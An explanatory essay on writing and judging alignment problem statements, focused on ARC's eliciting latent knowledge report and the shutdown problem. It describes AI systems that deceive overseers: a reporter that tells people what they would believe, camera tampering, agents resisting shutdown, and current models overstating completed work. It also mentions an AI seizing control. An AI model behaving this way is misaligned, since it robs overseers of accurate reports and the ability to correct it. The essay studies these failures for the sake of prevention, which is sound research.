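# Precise problem statements as a research output in AI alignment, and how to judge them

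## What a problem statement is and why anyone would pay for one

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of the problems it studies are already everyday ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) gives one researcher's account of systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The deeper worry is how people could supervise a system smarter than themselves, which *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* lists first among its reasons to expect difficulty. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that the word "alignment" covers several technical aims that may conflict, although it acknowledges having no surveys or citation counts to support this.

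Much alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a model, measure how often it deceives or cheats, and try to reduce the rate. Conceptual alignment research proceeds mainly by argument, definition and thought experiment. For example, a researcher might describe a way a future system could go wrong, or work out a training scheme that nobody can test yet. One of Joe Carlsmith's examples in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) is the 2018 proposal to supervise AI systems by having them debate.

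Work of this kind gives a funder few of the usual milestones, such as benchmark scores, replication by another laboratory, or a proof that mathematicians can check. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some domains, they check whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, experiments and predictions eventually settle questions, with help from mathematics, though no single number does. In conceptual research, people mainly evaluate work by "thinking about it" and then arguing, and no later result reveals the answer. He considers the human record at this weak, because philosophers and futurists keep disagreeing in a way that physicists mostly don't.

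Alignment has a further difficulty, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sets out for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Researchers want to know whether a deployed model takes harmful actions that its makers did not intend, but they can't safely find out by deploying a dangerous model. They use stand-ins instead, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much the results reveal about the deployed model.

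Progress can be quick when an alignment problem does come with a score. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* covers one such problem, in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. The score is 0 if the stronger model does no better than the weak one and 1 if it does as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Copies of Anthropic's model Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. That is one score on two small models, and Anthropic still calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026). But a conceptual researcher has no such number to show at the end of a grant, so the funder has to read the work and judge it.

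### Problem statements and their neighbours

A conceptual researcher can write a problem statement, a text that describes an unsolved problem by setting out what a solver starts with, what the solver has to produce, and what would count as a solution. A statement is crisp when it is precise enough that competent readers usually agree on whether a proposed answer succeeds.

The best-known case in alignment is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, published in December 2021. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) start from a model that predicts what cameras will show. They want to train it to report things it has worked out that the cameras miss, such as that somebody tampered with a camera. They count a training strategy as a solution if they try hard to find a plausible case where it fails and can't.

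People often call several other kinds of text problem statements. One is the research agenda, which sets out the questions a group wants people to work on. AISI's agenda for its grant programme, *Our priority research areas*, is based on two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. A judge couldn't mark an answer to either question right or wrong.

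A definition fixes what a word means. For example, Bowkis and colleagues call an AI agent "scheming" if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Definitions like this are useful, and a good problem statement will usually contain a few, but a definition alone gives researchers nothing to solve.

An open problem can be worded almost identically to a theorem, but only the theorem comes with a proof. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians have proved that such grids exist with 4k rows for every k up to 166. The first open case is k = 167, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of mathematical problems that Google DeepMind maintains in a language a computer can check.

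Finally, a proposed solution is an attempt to solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues begin with the obvious one for ELK, which is to train the model on easy questions that people can answer correctly and hope that its honesty carries over to hard ones. They propose it mainly to refute it.

### The case for paying

When ARC announced its report, it named as the main contribution a set of possible approaches and "a more precise discussion" of why the problem seems difficult and important. Christiano and colleagues say that many researchers had pointed at similar problems over the previous ten years. ARC therefore took credit for precision rather than for discovering the problem, which raises the question of what precision is worth.

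The most obvious benefit of a precise problem statement is that other people can start working on the problem. ARC hoped readers would understand its work well enough to "start to do it themselves". The best evidence that this happens comes from mathematics. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions scattered over decades of papers, and Thomas Bloom gathered them into an online index, with a page and a discussion thread for each. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), say the index has greatly helped people find and solve the problems. *Formal Conjectures* reports that one AI system, run on its whole collection, solved several open problems without human help, nine of them from Erdős. It also describes how a statement written in advance can help check a claimed result. When mathematicians announced a counterexample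 to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about polynomial maps, a formal proof checked against the version already in the collection confirmed it.

It is less clear how far this applies to alignment. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what a proof is, so a newcomer needed little more than a tidy list of questions. Alignment researchers have no comparable agreement on what counts as a solution, so a newcomer to ELK has to learn ARC's standard of success along with the question.

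A careful statement also shows which familiar ideas miss the difficulty. Most people who hear about the tampered camera suggest more cameras. That doesn't satisfy Christiano and colleagues, because extra sensors may stop working against a sophisticated enough system, and the people in charge would still have an AI that searches for ways to fool them. A reader who disagrees can now say which of those two points is wrong. Without the written statement, that reader and ARC would probably have misunderstood each other.

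A precise problem statement can also help people notice failure. Bowkis and colleagues worry about alignment research that looks convincing but contains errors no reviewer catches. A success condition gives reviewers something to check the work against. Sometimes writing the statement reveals a fault in the question itself. When several people tried to formalize one Erdős question, their attempts showed that the original wording needed extra conditions to capture what mathematicians wanted to know.

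Readers can agree on whether an answer meets a precise problem statement, but somebody still has to make a fuzzy judgement about whether it was the right statement to write. Most of the objections to paying for statements concern that judgement.

### The case against

Problem statements are easy to produce. *Formal Conjectures* alone lists 1,642 open ones. Anthropic made a public list of research directions in AI safety by asking members of its alignment team to write up problems they thought important, then sorting the results into categories. COLT, the main conference on the theory of machine learning, has to discourage weak entries to its open problems session. Its *Call for Open Problems* (2026) tells authors to reconsider unless a paper solving the problem would clearly earn a place at the conference.

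Even the label "open" means less than it seems to. Sawhney and Sellke explain that on Bloom's index it means, roughly, that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. A problem can also stay unsolved because few people cared about it, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against mistaking obscurity for difficulty.

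Good statements may be scarcer than this suggests. In 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities looked at whether somebody should run an alignment prize worth tens of millions of dollars or more, and concluded that the main bottleneck was the lack of a question worth the money. This is weak evidence, since the author had spent about sixteen hours on it and had no experience with prizes. But it fits with COLT's organisers implying that there are many questions but few they want.

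The more serious objection is that an author can make a problem precise by dropping whatever was hard. This happens even in mathematics, where the original question is usually fairly precise. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 entries that were written in a formal language but failed to capture what the mathematician meant. *From Solvers to Research* points out that a proof of a weakened version doesn't settle the intended conjecture. Alignment problems start as worries in ordinary prose, so an author can lose far more in making them precise, and no proof checker will detect the loss.

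The alignment team at UK AISI observes in its research agenda that researchers who can't tell which problems are most critical drift towards those that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect the others. A precise statement of the wrong problem could well make this drift worse, since it gives people something attractive to work on.

Some critics go further and doubt the whole approach. The blog essay *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) argues from intellectual history that most fields have made dismal progress without a steady stream of new evidence, and that we should expect the same of alignment worked out in advance. Carlsmith is more sympathetic, but he is cautiously optimistic that the next big step, AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as top human experts, will not need major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If he is right, a brilliant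 problem statement is worth less than its admirers think. But he also notes that experimenters have since been able to test some ideas that began as pure argument, including ones about AI systems that deceive their trainers. Those experiments could not have been run until someone had stated the ideas.

I think it's a mistake to fund a problem statement for its precision alone, and funders have to find out what the author gave up to get that precision.

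### How money reaches this work

Grants and salaries are the only common forms of funding that pay for writing a problem statement. They pay for a researcher's time, and a problem statement is one thing that may come out of it. Anthropic's staff, for example, produced their list of open problems as a by-product of jobs they already had.

In a prize contest, the organiser writes the question and pays for answers. ARC did this with ELK in 2022. Another contest, AI Alignment Awards, offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems from earlier papers, one of them about shutting down advanced AI systems. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, put $75,000 towards the shutdown contest. AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions and gave seven final prizes of between $5,000 and $16,000.

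Applicants to a call for proposals can choose their own problem, but they are funded for their plan to solve it. The largest recent example is AISI's *The Alignment Project*, which awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. It has closed to applications, and AISI thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

### Four questions for a judge

No funder of alignment research seems to have published a rubric for judging a problem statement as a finished piece of work. The closest is AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, which explains how assessors score proposed projects. The application form has a 500-word "Problem Statement" box, but applicants also use it to explain how they would solve the problem and why their work is new. Assessors then judge whether the proposal is relevant, which includes having a "well-defined" problem, whether it is feasible,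 innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver.

Outside alignment, a few groups judge problem statements themselves. COLT wants a clear statement, its motivation, the known partial results and barriers, and enough background for a general reader in the field, within four pages. *Open problem structure*, from the mathematics website Open Problem Garden, rates importance on a four-step scale from "low" to "outstanding". For Highlights' *Highlighted Problems of the Year*, the organisers of a 2026 computer science conference choose three problems by importance and by how widely people recognise them. These criteria serve communities that mostly trust their own questions. They don't check whether a statement still captures the worry behind it, which is the test that statements in alignment are most likely to fail.

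Four questions cover the subject better, and the discussion below takes them in order. No funder has adopted them as an official rubric.

- Is the statement faithful? It is faithful if solving it as written would remove the worry that prompted it.
- Does it only narrow the question? Narrowing means replacing a broad question with a smaller one that is easier to state or to attack. Almost every crisp statement does some of this, and the judge has to work out whether the smaller question still belongs to the larger one or whether the author has changed the subject.
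- Is the problem tractable, meaning that effort now is likely to bring progress people can recognise?
- Is it important, in that a solution would make a large difference to whether advanced AI is safe?

A judge who considers only tractability or only importance will choose badly. Judged on tractability alone, Anthropic's weak-teacher problem always beats ELK, because solutions to the weak-teacher problem get a score between 0 and 1. A judge who considered only importance would choose AISI's two broad challenges, which matter as much as anything in the field, even though nobody can grade proposed solutions to them.

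## The ELK problem statement, step by step

### The vault and the camera

Christiano and colleagues begin with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, built to protect a diamond. It is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate most of the machinery, so an AI system operates it.

The system relies on a predictor, a trained model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera would show if the vault carried them out. People rate some of these forecasts, and another model learns to imitate the ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences for one whose forecast would get a high rating. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge a plan by its predicted footage.

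But very different plans can produce the same footage. If the vault stops the thief, the camera shows a diamond on a pedestal. It shows the same thing if somebody has swapped in a convincing fake or hacked the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post that retells the problem for general readers, the thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. The search compares only footage, so it could pick any of these plans. Sending a guard to look doesn't solve the problem either. Christiano and colleagues count the guard as one more sensor, and a capable enough system could overpower the guard and write the report itself.

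But the predictor got the footage right. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that it couldn't have done so without working out, in some sense, that the camera would stop showing the real room. The problem is to elicit this latent knowledge. People know what it means for a camera to show something other than the room in front of it, and they can ask about that without settling whether an AI can "lie". An owner who could ask whether the diamond is still there, and trust the answer, could reject the bad plans without understanding how they worked.

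### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues add a part called the reporter to get at this knowledge. They picture the predictor first working out what is going on and then producing the footage. The reporter reads the results of the first stage and answers questions about them in ordinary language.

A reporter learns from questions paired with correct answers, but people can't reliably answer questions about the cases that matter most, where the tampering is good enough to fool them. The obvious strategy is therefore to train only on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, using plans simple enough for people to follow, and sometimes tampers with the camera in ways everyone notices. People answer questions about these episodes, and the reporter learns to match their answers. Its honesty could well carry over to harder plans, because the predictor has already computed what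 happened, and putting that into words may be the easiest way for a reporter to answer.

To find out how the strategy could fail, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" fills in some details about how the predictor reasons. It supposes that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. The predictor fixes the variables whose values it already has, the actions and the footage so far, then works out probabilities for all the others and reads off its forecast. The people labelling the data also reason with a Bayes net in this example, but with different variables. A person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording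 what is there.

Training could now produce either of two reporters. The direct translator answers from the predictor's inferences about the world. In this example, it searches the points in space for the diamond, then converts the diamond's position into the person's terms. The human simulator answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. It takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and runs them through a copy of the person's Bayes net.

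| What happens | What the camera shows | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | Yes | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| The thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond on the pedestal | No | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

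The two reporters give different answers only about the perfect fake, which isn't in the training data. So they get the same loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce, and nothing in the data favours the honest one.

Mistakes in the labels make this worse, because the human simulator copies them and the direct translator doesn't. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about a chatbot trained on lists of right and wrong answers. If the person compiling the lists gets an answer wrong, "say what the questioner believes" fits the lists better than "tell the truth". Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels. They think careful labelling could make errors very rare, and the two reporters would fit even perfect labels equally well.

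"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that a real neural network is unlikely to contain a tidy Bayes net. It argues that a predictor could plausibly reason this way about some things some of the time, and that a training strategy shouldn't fail if it does. It adds that there is no apparent reason why a strategy that works on a messy real model would fail on this simple one.

### The formal statement

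An appendix called "Self-contained problem statement" restates all this without the vault. The solver starts with what the authors call the unaligned benchmark, roughly the system that somebody would build if they ignored the problem. It consists of

- a model architecture *M*, with adjustable numbers θ;
- a loss function ℒ, which scores how badly the model does its job;
- a training algorithm that finds the setting θ\* which makes the loss small.

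The loss could measure how well the model predicts video or the labels people give to images, or how well an agent does at some real-world task. The problem is therefore much more general than the diamond story.

The solver has to supply a modified architecture, *M*⁺, and a modified way of training it. *M*⁺ takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs as *M*, but once it has produced them it can also answer a question *Q* in natural language. Training it must take a similar amount of computation. The solution succeeds if the trained *M*⁺ meets three conditions:

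1. It runs in similar time to the trained benchmark.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is similar to the benchmark's.
3. When somebody asks it *Q*, it gives an answer *A* that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some other answer *A′*.

The limits on training cost, running time and loss are meant to keep the solution competitive. Without them, a solver could submit a much weaker model with no latent knowledge worth eliciting, or a training method that costs a thousand times as much. Christiano and colleagues expect some developers to build whatever is most effective, even at significant risk, so they want an honest system that costs little more than a dishonest one.

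The condition forbids an answer only when *M*⁺ clearly knows a better one, so a model that never worked out that the diamond is a fake can say that it's real and still pass. The model also doesn't have to volunteer anything. The whole problem statement therefore depends on what it means for a model to know something.

### What it means for a model to know

The authors call the definition of knowledge the "meat" of the problem statement, and then admit that they don't have a formal one. Instead they list the features they look for when they want to show that a model gave answer *A* although it knew that *A′* was better. In plain words, the features are these:

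- The question is clearly about something real in the outside world, both in this case and in the training examples.
- The two answers are very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, the gap is large compared with the uncertainty.
- The thing in question has effects that sensors can pick up, and people roughly understand those effects.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words. It can predict what they would say about hypothetical cases, and it would answer correctly in cases where people can tell the answer, if that improved its score.
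- The thing matters to the model's own task, so that its best output depends on it.
- Something inside the model's computation reliably tracks the thing, and this is part of the reason the model scores well.
- In this particular case, the model's output scores much better in the real world, where *A′* is right, than it would in an alternative world where *A* was right. The same internal feature explains the difference.

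A theft that leaves a fake behind fits most of this list easily. Whether the diamond is in the room is a clear question with two very different answers, and a predictor has to keep track of the diamond to forecast the robbery. The comparison with an alternative world is harder to apply. If the fake is perfect, the later footage looks the same whether or not the theft happened, so those two worlds get the same score. The scores would differ if the theft were compared with a version in which the thief forgot to bring the fake. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" refers only to "some kind of counterfactual" and doesn't say how to choose it.

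They don't claim that a model must have all these features to know something, and they don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary model. They do think that a case with every feature is compelling evidence against a proposed solution, although a defender of the proposal can still argue that the model didn't really know.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has a reasonable excuse for leaving its central word, "know", undefined. In December 2021, every proposal its authors knew of failed in cases where nobody would dispute that the model knew better. They expected the field to have made significant progress by the time people started arguing over whether the model really knew. They don't expect a formal definition until somebody solves the problem, and until then they rely on human judgement, which they call unsatisfying.

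This excuse works for people who want to show that a proposal fails, since they can pick an obvious case. It helps much less with proving that ELK is impossible, because an impossibility proof has to cover every proposal, including those that fail only in unclear cases, where the missing definition matters a great deal.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also reduces the need for a definition by limiting the questions to those that already mean something to the person asking, and that would have a clear answer if the person understood what had happened. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says seven, but tiny machines in his brain nudged him towards it. A reporter can attribute that to chance, because people treat such choices as random. But if she asks for the capital of France and a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers it, the reporter would be plainly wrong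 to say that he answered "Paris" because he learned it in school.

### What counts as a counterexample

Christiano and colleagues test proposals by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. One person can play both sides. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which means saying how the predictor works inside and how the people labelling the data reason.
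3. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy might produce instead.
5. The builder can object that the test case is implausible, or ask for more detail and look for a contradiction.

If the objection succeeds, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. The breaker won the first round with the test case of two Bayes nets and its human simulator.

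The breaker only has to show that the test case is plausible, not that it is likely. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses this worst-case standard because a method that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, with little time to find another. The standard also saves time, since a simple imaginary case can rule out a strategy without an experiment.

A bad answer counts as a counterexample only if the breaker can argue three things about it.

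- The model understands the question. It's enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the real one is a clear case of theft. Replacing its atoms one at a time over many years isn't clear enough.
- The model knows the answer is wrong. Usually this means it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

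*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* does not let the breaker propose reporters with absurd habits, such as answering correctly except in 2022, when they say "banana", because ordinary training methods would probably prevent them. Both players can leave details out, as mathematicians do in an informal proof, but must be able to supply them on request. If a counterexample fails when somebody tries to make it precise, the paper treats this as a sign of too much trust in intuition.

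This makes the game a partial replacement for the feedback that conceptual research usually lacks. Christiano and colleagues compare its role to that of proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones. The comparison is generous, since mathematicians can point to the error in a wrong proof, while two players of this game can disagree about what is plausible with nobody to settle it.

### From better labels to ontology identification

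After the human simulator defeated the easy-cases strategy, the builder naturally looked for better labels. Training would penalize the human simulator if the data included cases where people watching the footage got the answer wrong and the correct label came from another source.

One way to get such cases is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, checks those, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

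The breaker replies with a better human simulator, one that imitates an ideally thorough person who checks all hundred weaknesses. It catches every trick a human operator could play and fails only when the AI uses something no person knows about, such as a fact about transistors that might let the AI corrupt the camera's memory while everything looks normal. No human operator could have put that trick into the training data on purpose.

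So the builder tries to increase people's knowledge. AI assistants could help people run experiments, consider new theories and understand the world better, and an operator who knew more could set harder traps. Researchers had already proposed ways to train such assistants safely, including debate. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes for the sake of argument that these methods work and that the assistants are honest.

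Even then, the strategy may take too much computation. The predictor learns through gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a network's numbers step by step to reduce its error. People learn by testing ideas they can understand, which may take more computation. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful AlphaFold might take far less computation than training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The formal statement allows only a similar amount of computation, so people and their assistants could reach the limit before they learn everything the predictor knows. Without that limit, this counterexample would not apply.

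The builder then proposes using gradient descent to improve people's Bayes net too. In a speculative method called imitative generalization, an algorithm searches for the change to the net that would let people make the best predictions. People adopt the new net, use it to operate the vault, and label the results. If the method works, people get a model about as good as the predictor using about the same resources.

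The best net may not contain anything people recognise, such as a variable for "diamond" or "robber". Worse, the old names might remain while their meanings change without anyone noticing. People would then have a model that predicts the footage very well but would not know how to use it to answer a question about the diamond.

An ontology is the set of basic concepts someone uses to describe the world, and ontology identification is the task of matching the model's concepts to human ones. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the special case of ELK in which the model works by inference in a probabilistic model, and the main difficulty is finding how that probabilistic model corresponds to the human one. ARC called this mapping the core difficulty when it announced the report.

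An AI might think in terms of atoms while people think in terms of solid objects, or it might predict society from strange large-scale patterns that don't involve what individual people want. The main worry in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a messier mismatch, where the AI's way of thinking doesn't contain anything a person would call a concept.

They don't think this makes the problem hopeless. They compare it to aliens giving us the code for a simulation of our universe, along with a video of what happens in it. Working out the code from scratch might take tens of thousands of years. But somebody who could run it and watch the results might match the code to everyday life much sooner, and the match might seem obvious once they saw it. But they also want a description of how people would recognise the right match for any model, and they don't have one. They are very unsure how much of ELK's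 remaining difficulty comes from ontology identification, and say it could be 50% or 5%.

### Penalising the human simulator

Better labels had not separated the two reporters, so Christiano and colleagues looked for differences in how the reporters work. Adding the right penalty to the training loss would make the human simulator score worse.

One idea is to penalise complex reporters. The human simulator needs a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the dictionary can get longer as the predictor gets larger, while the human model stays the same size. An appendix shows how this happens in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and have learned to recognise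 objects by how these counts change, such as an object of size five that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, while the human simulator only has to store the rules people use. With large enough objects, the patterns could take more space than the rules, and the penalty would then favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator.

Another idea uses timing. If the predictor works through events in order, the direct translator can report a theft as soon as the predictor has worked out that it happens, while the human simulator needs the whole footage to determine what a person would notice. A penalty on how much of the predictor's work a reporter needs should therefore favour honesty. The breaker responds with a careful robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, then steals it only if nobody will find out. Once the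 camera is rigged, it's certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter that stops at that point and answers "safe" needs less of the predictor's work than the honest one.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with a man hired to translate Chinese. If you secretly play him a recording in Klingon and he translates it just as fluently, he has probably been making things up. Similarly, a human simulator depends so little on the predictor's inner workings that it should keep giving fluent answers when paired with a different predictor. But a bad reporter could check whether it has the predictor it expects and output nonsense if it doesn't. That check adds very little complexity to the reporter when the predictor is simple to describe, for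 example if it consists of a few laws of physics applied to a huge number of atoms.

None of these penalties solves ELK in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues still thought the timing and speed ideas gave the direct translator a real advantage, and they ended the report unsure whether ELK contains a fundamental difficulty or just a series of technical ones.

### What a newcomer can start with, and what stays vague

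The pair of reporters is probably the most useful part for a newcomer, because finding a training method that produces the direct translator instead of the human simulator is a task they can start on right away. The worked rounds also help by showing which ideas have failed and exactly why. The formal statement uses standard machine learning terms, so researchers who would rather skip the diamond story can start there.

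There is some evidence that outsiders understood the task. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals from a contest in early 2022. It groups about 90% of them into a few families, each with a counterexample, and says that most proposals explored approaches ARC had also considered. The overlap is a little disappointing, since it means fewer new ideas, but it suggests that the entrants were working on the same problem as ARC.

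Some proposals did extend the game. Sam Marks, one of the entrants, suggested requiring the reporter to be continuous. For example, a robber might hide the theft behind a screen showing a film of the untouched room, putting the screen up faster on each attempt until, on the tenth, it appears between two camera frames and nobody can see it go up. The direct translator answers almost identically about the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost nothing has changed in the room, but the human simulator switches suddenly from "gone" to "safe". So training could penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the sentences but greatly changes the world they describe, so the direct translator's answers would jump as well.

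Readers' experiences were mixed. In reviews posted later under the Alignment Research Center's announcement, one contestant, who was new to AI safety at the time, said that most of the report's value came from seeing the builder and breaker at work. The same person said people were confused about whether ELK is the whole alignment problem, where the predictor comes from, and whether the reporter would itself have to be superintelligent. Another reader praised the report but gave up after a few pages, and thought Christiano's earlier essay on his research method was a better introduction. These are only a few readers, and the prize money also drew attention to the problem, so it's hard to say how much the writing achieved by itself.

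Several parts of the statement are vague. It gives no figures for "similar" time, loss and computation, so a method that doubled training time might or might not qualify. The direct translator is clear in the examples, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no general way to specify the functions it should compute, or even to show that they exist. The players also need somebody to decide which test cases are plausible. ARC did this during the contest, and it admits that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and that its standards shifted slightly between the first and second halves.

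Ontology identification has no sharp boundary either. The ELK report considered the title "narrow ontology identification" but preferred ELK, partly because ontology identification proved very hard to state precisely without a well-defined way to separate a model that only does inference from one that also learns or plans internally. A newcomer who wants to work on ontology identification has to judge its boundary from examples like the vault and the Game of Life.

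## Writing a problem statement: its parts and the forms it can take

### Eight parts, in order

Alignment has no standard template for a problem statement, but two of its best-known statements, ELK and the shutdown problem, contain mostly the same parts. The shutdown problem is how to build a capable AI system that lets people switch it off, and later work builds on the version in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). An author could draft the parts in the following order.

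It helps to start a problem statement with one concrete scenario, because otherwise every reader imagines a different one. Soares and colleagues cared about corrigibility, their word for a system's readiness to accept correction, which includes being honest with its programmers and repairing broken safety equipment. They focused on a single case, a button that makes the system stop, though they say they don't expect anyone to fit this button to a real system. Even this scenario leaves some room for different interpretations. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that the right response to a shutdown request may depend on the circumstances, so he restricts the problem to cases where the system would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

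The next part of a problem statement lists what the solver starts with, including anything unrealistic. Soares and colleagues provide two utility functions, which are rules that score every outcome. One is a flawed first attempt at specifying the programmers' goals, and the other rewards shutting down. They admit that having the second is unrealistic, since it's hard to define a safe shutdown for a machine that is halfway through constructing a building. If the statement leaves the starting point open, a solver can assume whatever makes the problem easy, for example that the programmers got the goals right the first time.

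A problem statement should also specify what the solver has to produce. For ELK, that is a new architecture and a way of training it. For the shutdown problem, it is a single utility function that combines one for normal operation with one for shutdown. Without this requirement, one person might submit a detector, another advice for developers, and a third an argument that the problem will never arise, and nobody could compare them.

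A problem statement should limit what a solution can sacrifice. ELK limits the added computation and lost performance, and the shutdown problem requires the agent to stay useful. Without this requirement, an agent that does nothing would be a solution, because it never interferes with its shutdown button. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, explains why such an agent wouldn't help: if researchers can only make agents that shut down but aren't useful, developers may choose to build useful agents that may not shut down.

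The test of success should tell people when an answer is good enough. People will disagree about whether an agent "behaves safely around its button", so the test has to be more precise, such as "the agent won't give up anything, however small, to change the chance that the button is pressed". Somebody can prove that a design passes that test. An author who omits the test will probably favour the answers that sound most like their own ideas.

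The author of a problem statement should specify which objections and solutions don't count. Christiano and colleagues exclude objections that depend on a muddled concept. Suppose people believe that miasma, a bad vapour, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. Nobody can say exactly how the AI should answer a question about miasma, so Christiano and colleagues wouldn't accept this case as evidence against a proposal. If they did, a critic could defeat any proposal with a puzzle about words. The author should also rule out superficial solutions, such as adding a penalty for deception to the agent's goals. Soares and colleagues find this unsatisfactory because the agent would still gain by finding some form of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

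A good problem statement describes the known attempts and explains why each one fails. One common suggestion is an agent that is uncertain about its goal and learns from human reactions. Soares and colleagues imagine people telling such an agent to maximise human inner satisfaction, believing they can stop it by showing that they are unhappy. The agent would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants please people more, and it would resist being switched off. If ARC's report hadn't explained so many failures, its contest would probably have drawn even more ideas that ARC had already considered. Ideas that nobody has defeated yet are also worth including. Of these, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining the reasons why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other, although they couldn't define a "reason".

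A problem statement should end with why the problem matters, and its author should check every other part against that reason. Christiano and colleagues say that they can link each of their counterexamples to a case where a powerful AI deliberately and permanently takes control away from people. An author who can't connect the details to the original concern may have drifted from it while drafting. People who later want to change a detail also need that connection to know which details matter.

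These parts can fit together in at least three forms.

### A challenge to find a method

ELK challenges the solver to find a method, in this case a way of training a model to report what it knows.

Other people had described much the same difficulty in different forms. John Wentworth's "pointers problem", which Christiano and colleagues consider essentially equivalent to ontology identification, asks which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables inside an agent's model of it. The answer to that question would be a theory, and it's hard to say when a theory is finished. If the problem is posed as a challenge to find a training method, someone can write a proposal in a paragraph and others can attack it straight away.

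This form makes failures easy to check, because a judge needs only one clear case where the method gives a bad answer. Success is much harder to check, because a counterexample might exist that nobody has looked hard enough to find. Before paying for a statement like this, a judge can test it by giving several competent people a few obvious proposals and seeing whether they agree on which ones fail.

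### An open conjecture

A conjecture is a claim that somebody believes but nobody has proved. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published one in 2025, in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It started from Timothy Gowers's question of why mathematicians sometimes believe unproved statements. For example, they widely believe that every digit appears equally often in π. As ARC describes his answer, a deviation would be an outrageous coincidence, and outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, there ought to be an explanation, and nobody has seen any sign of one.

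Nobody could prove or refute this principle as it stands, because "outrageous" and "reason" are too vague. ARC replaces them with facts about circuits, networks of simple gates that turn one string of 0s and 1s into another. *Two combinatorial MA-complete problems* (2020) gives the standard definition of a reversible gate as one whose output is a one-to-one function of its input, so another gate can undo it. A NOT gate, which flips a bit, is reversible, but an AND gate isn't, because three of the four possible pairs of input bits give the same output, 0. Circuits made only of reversible gates can run backwards.

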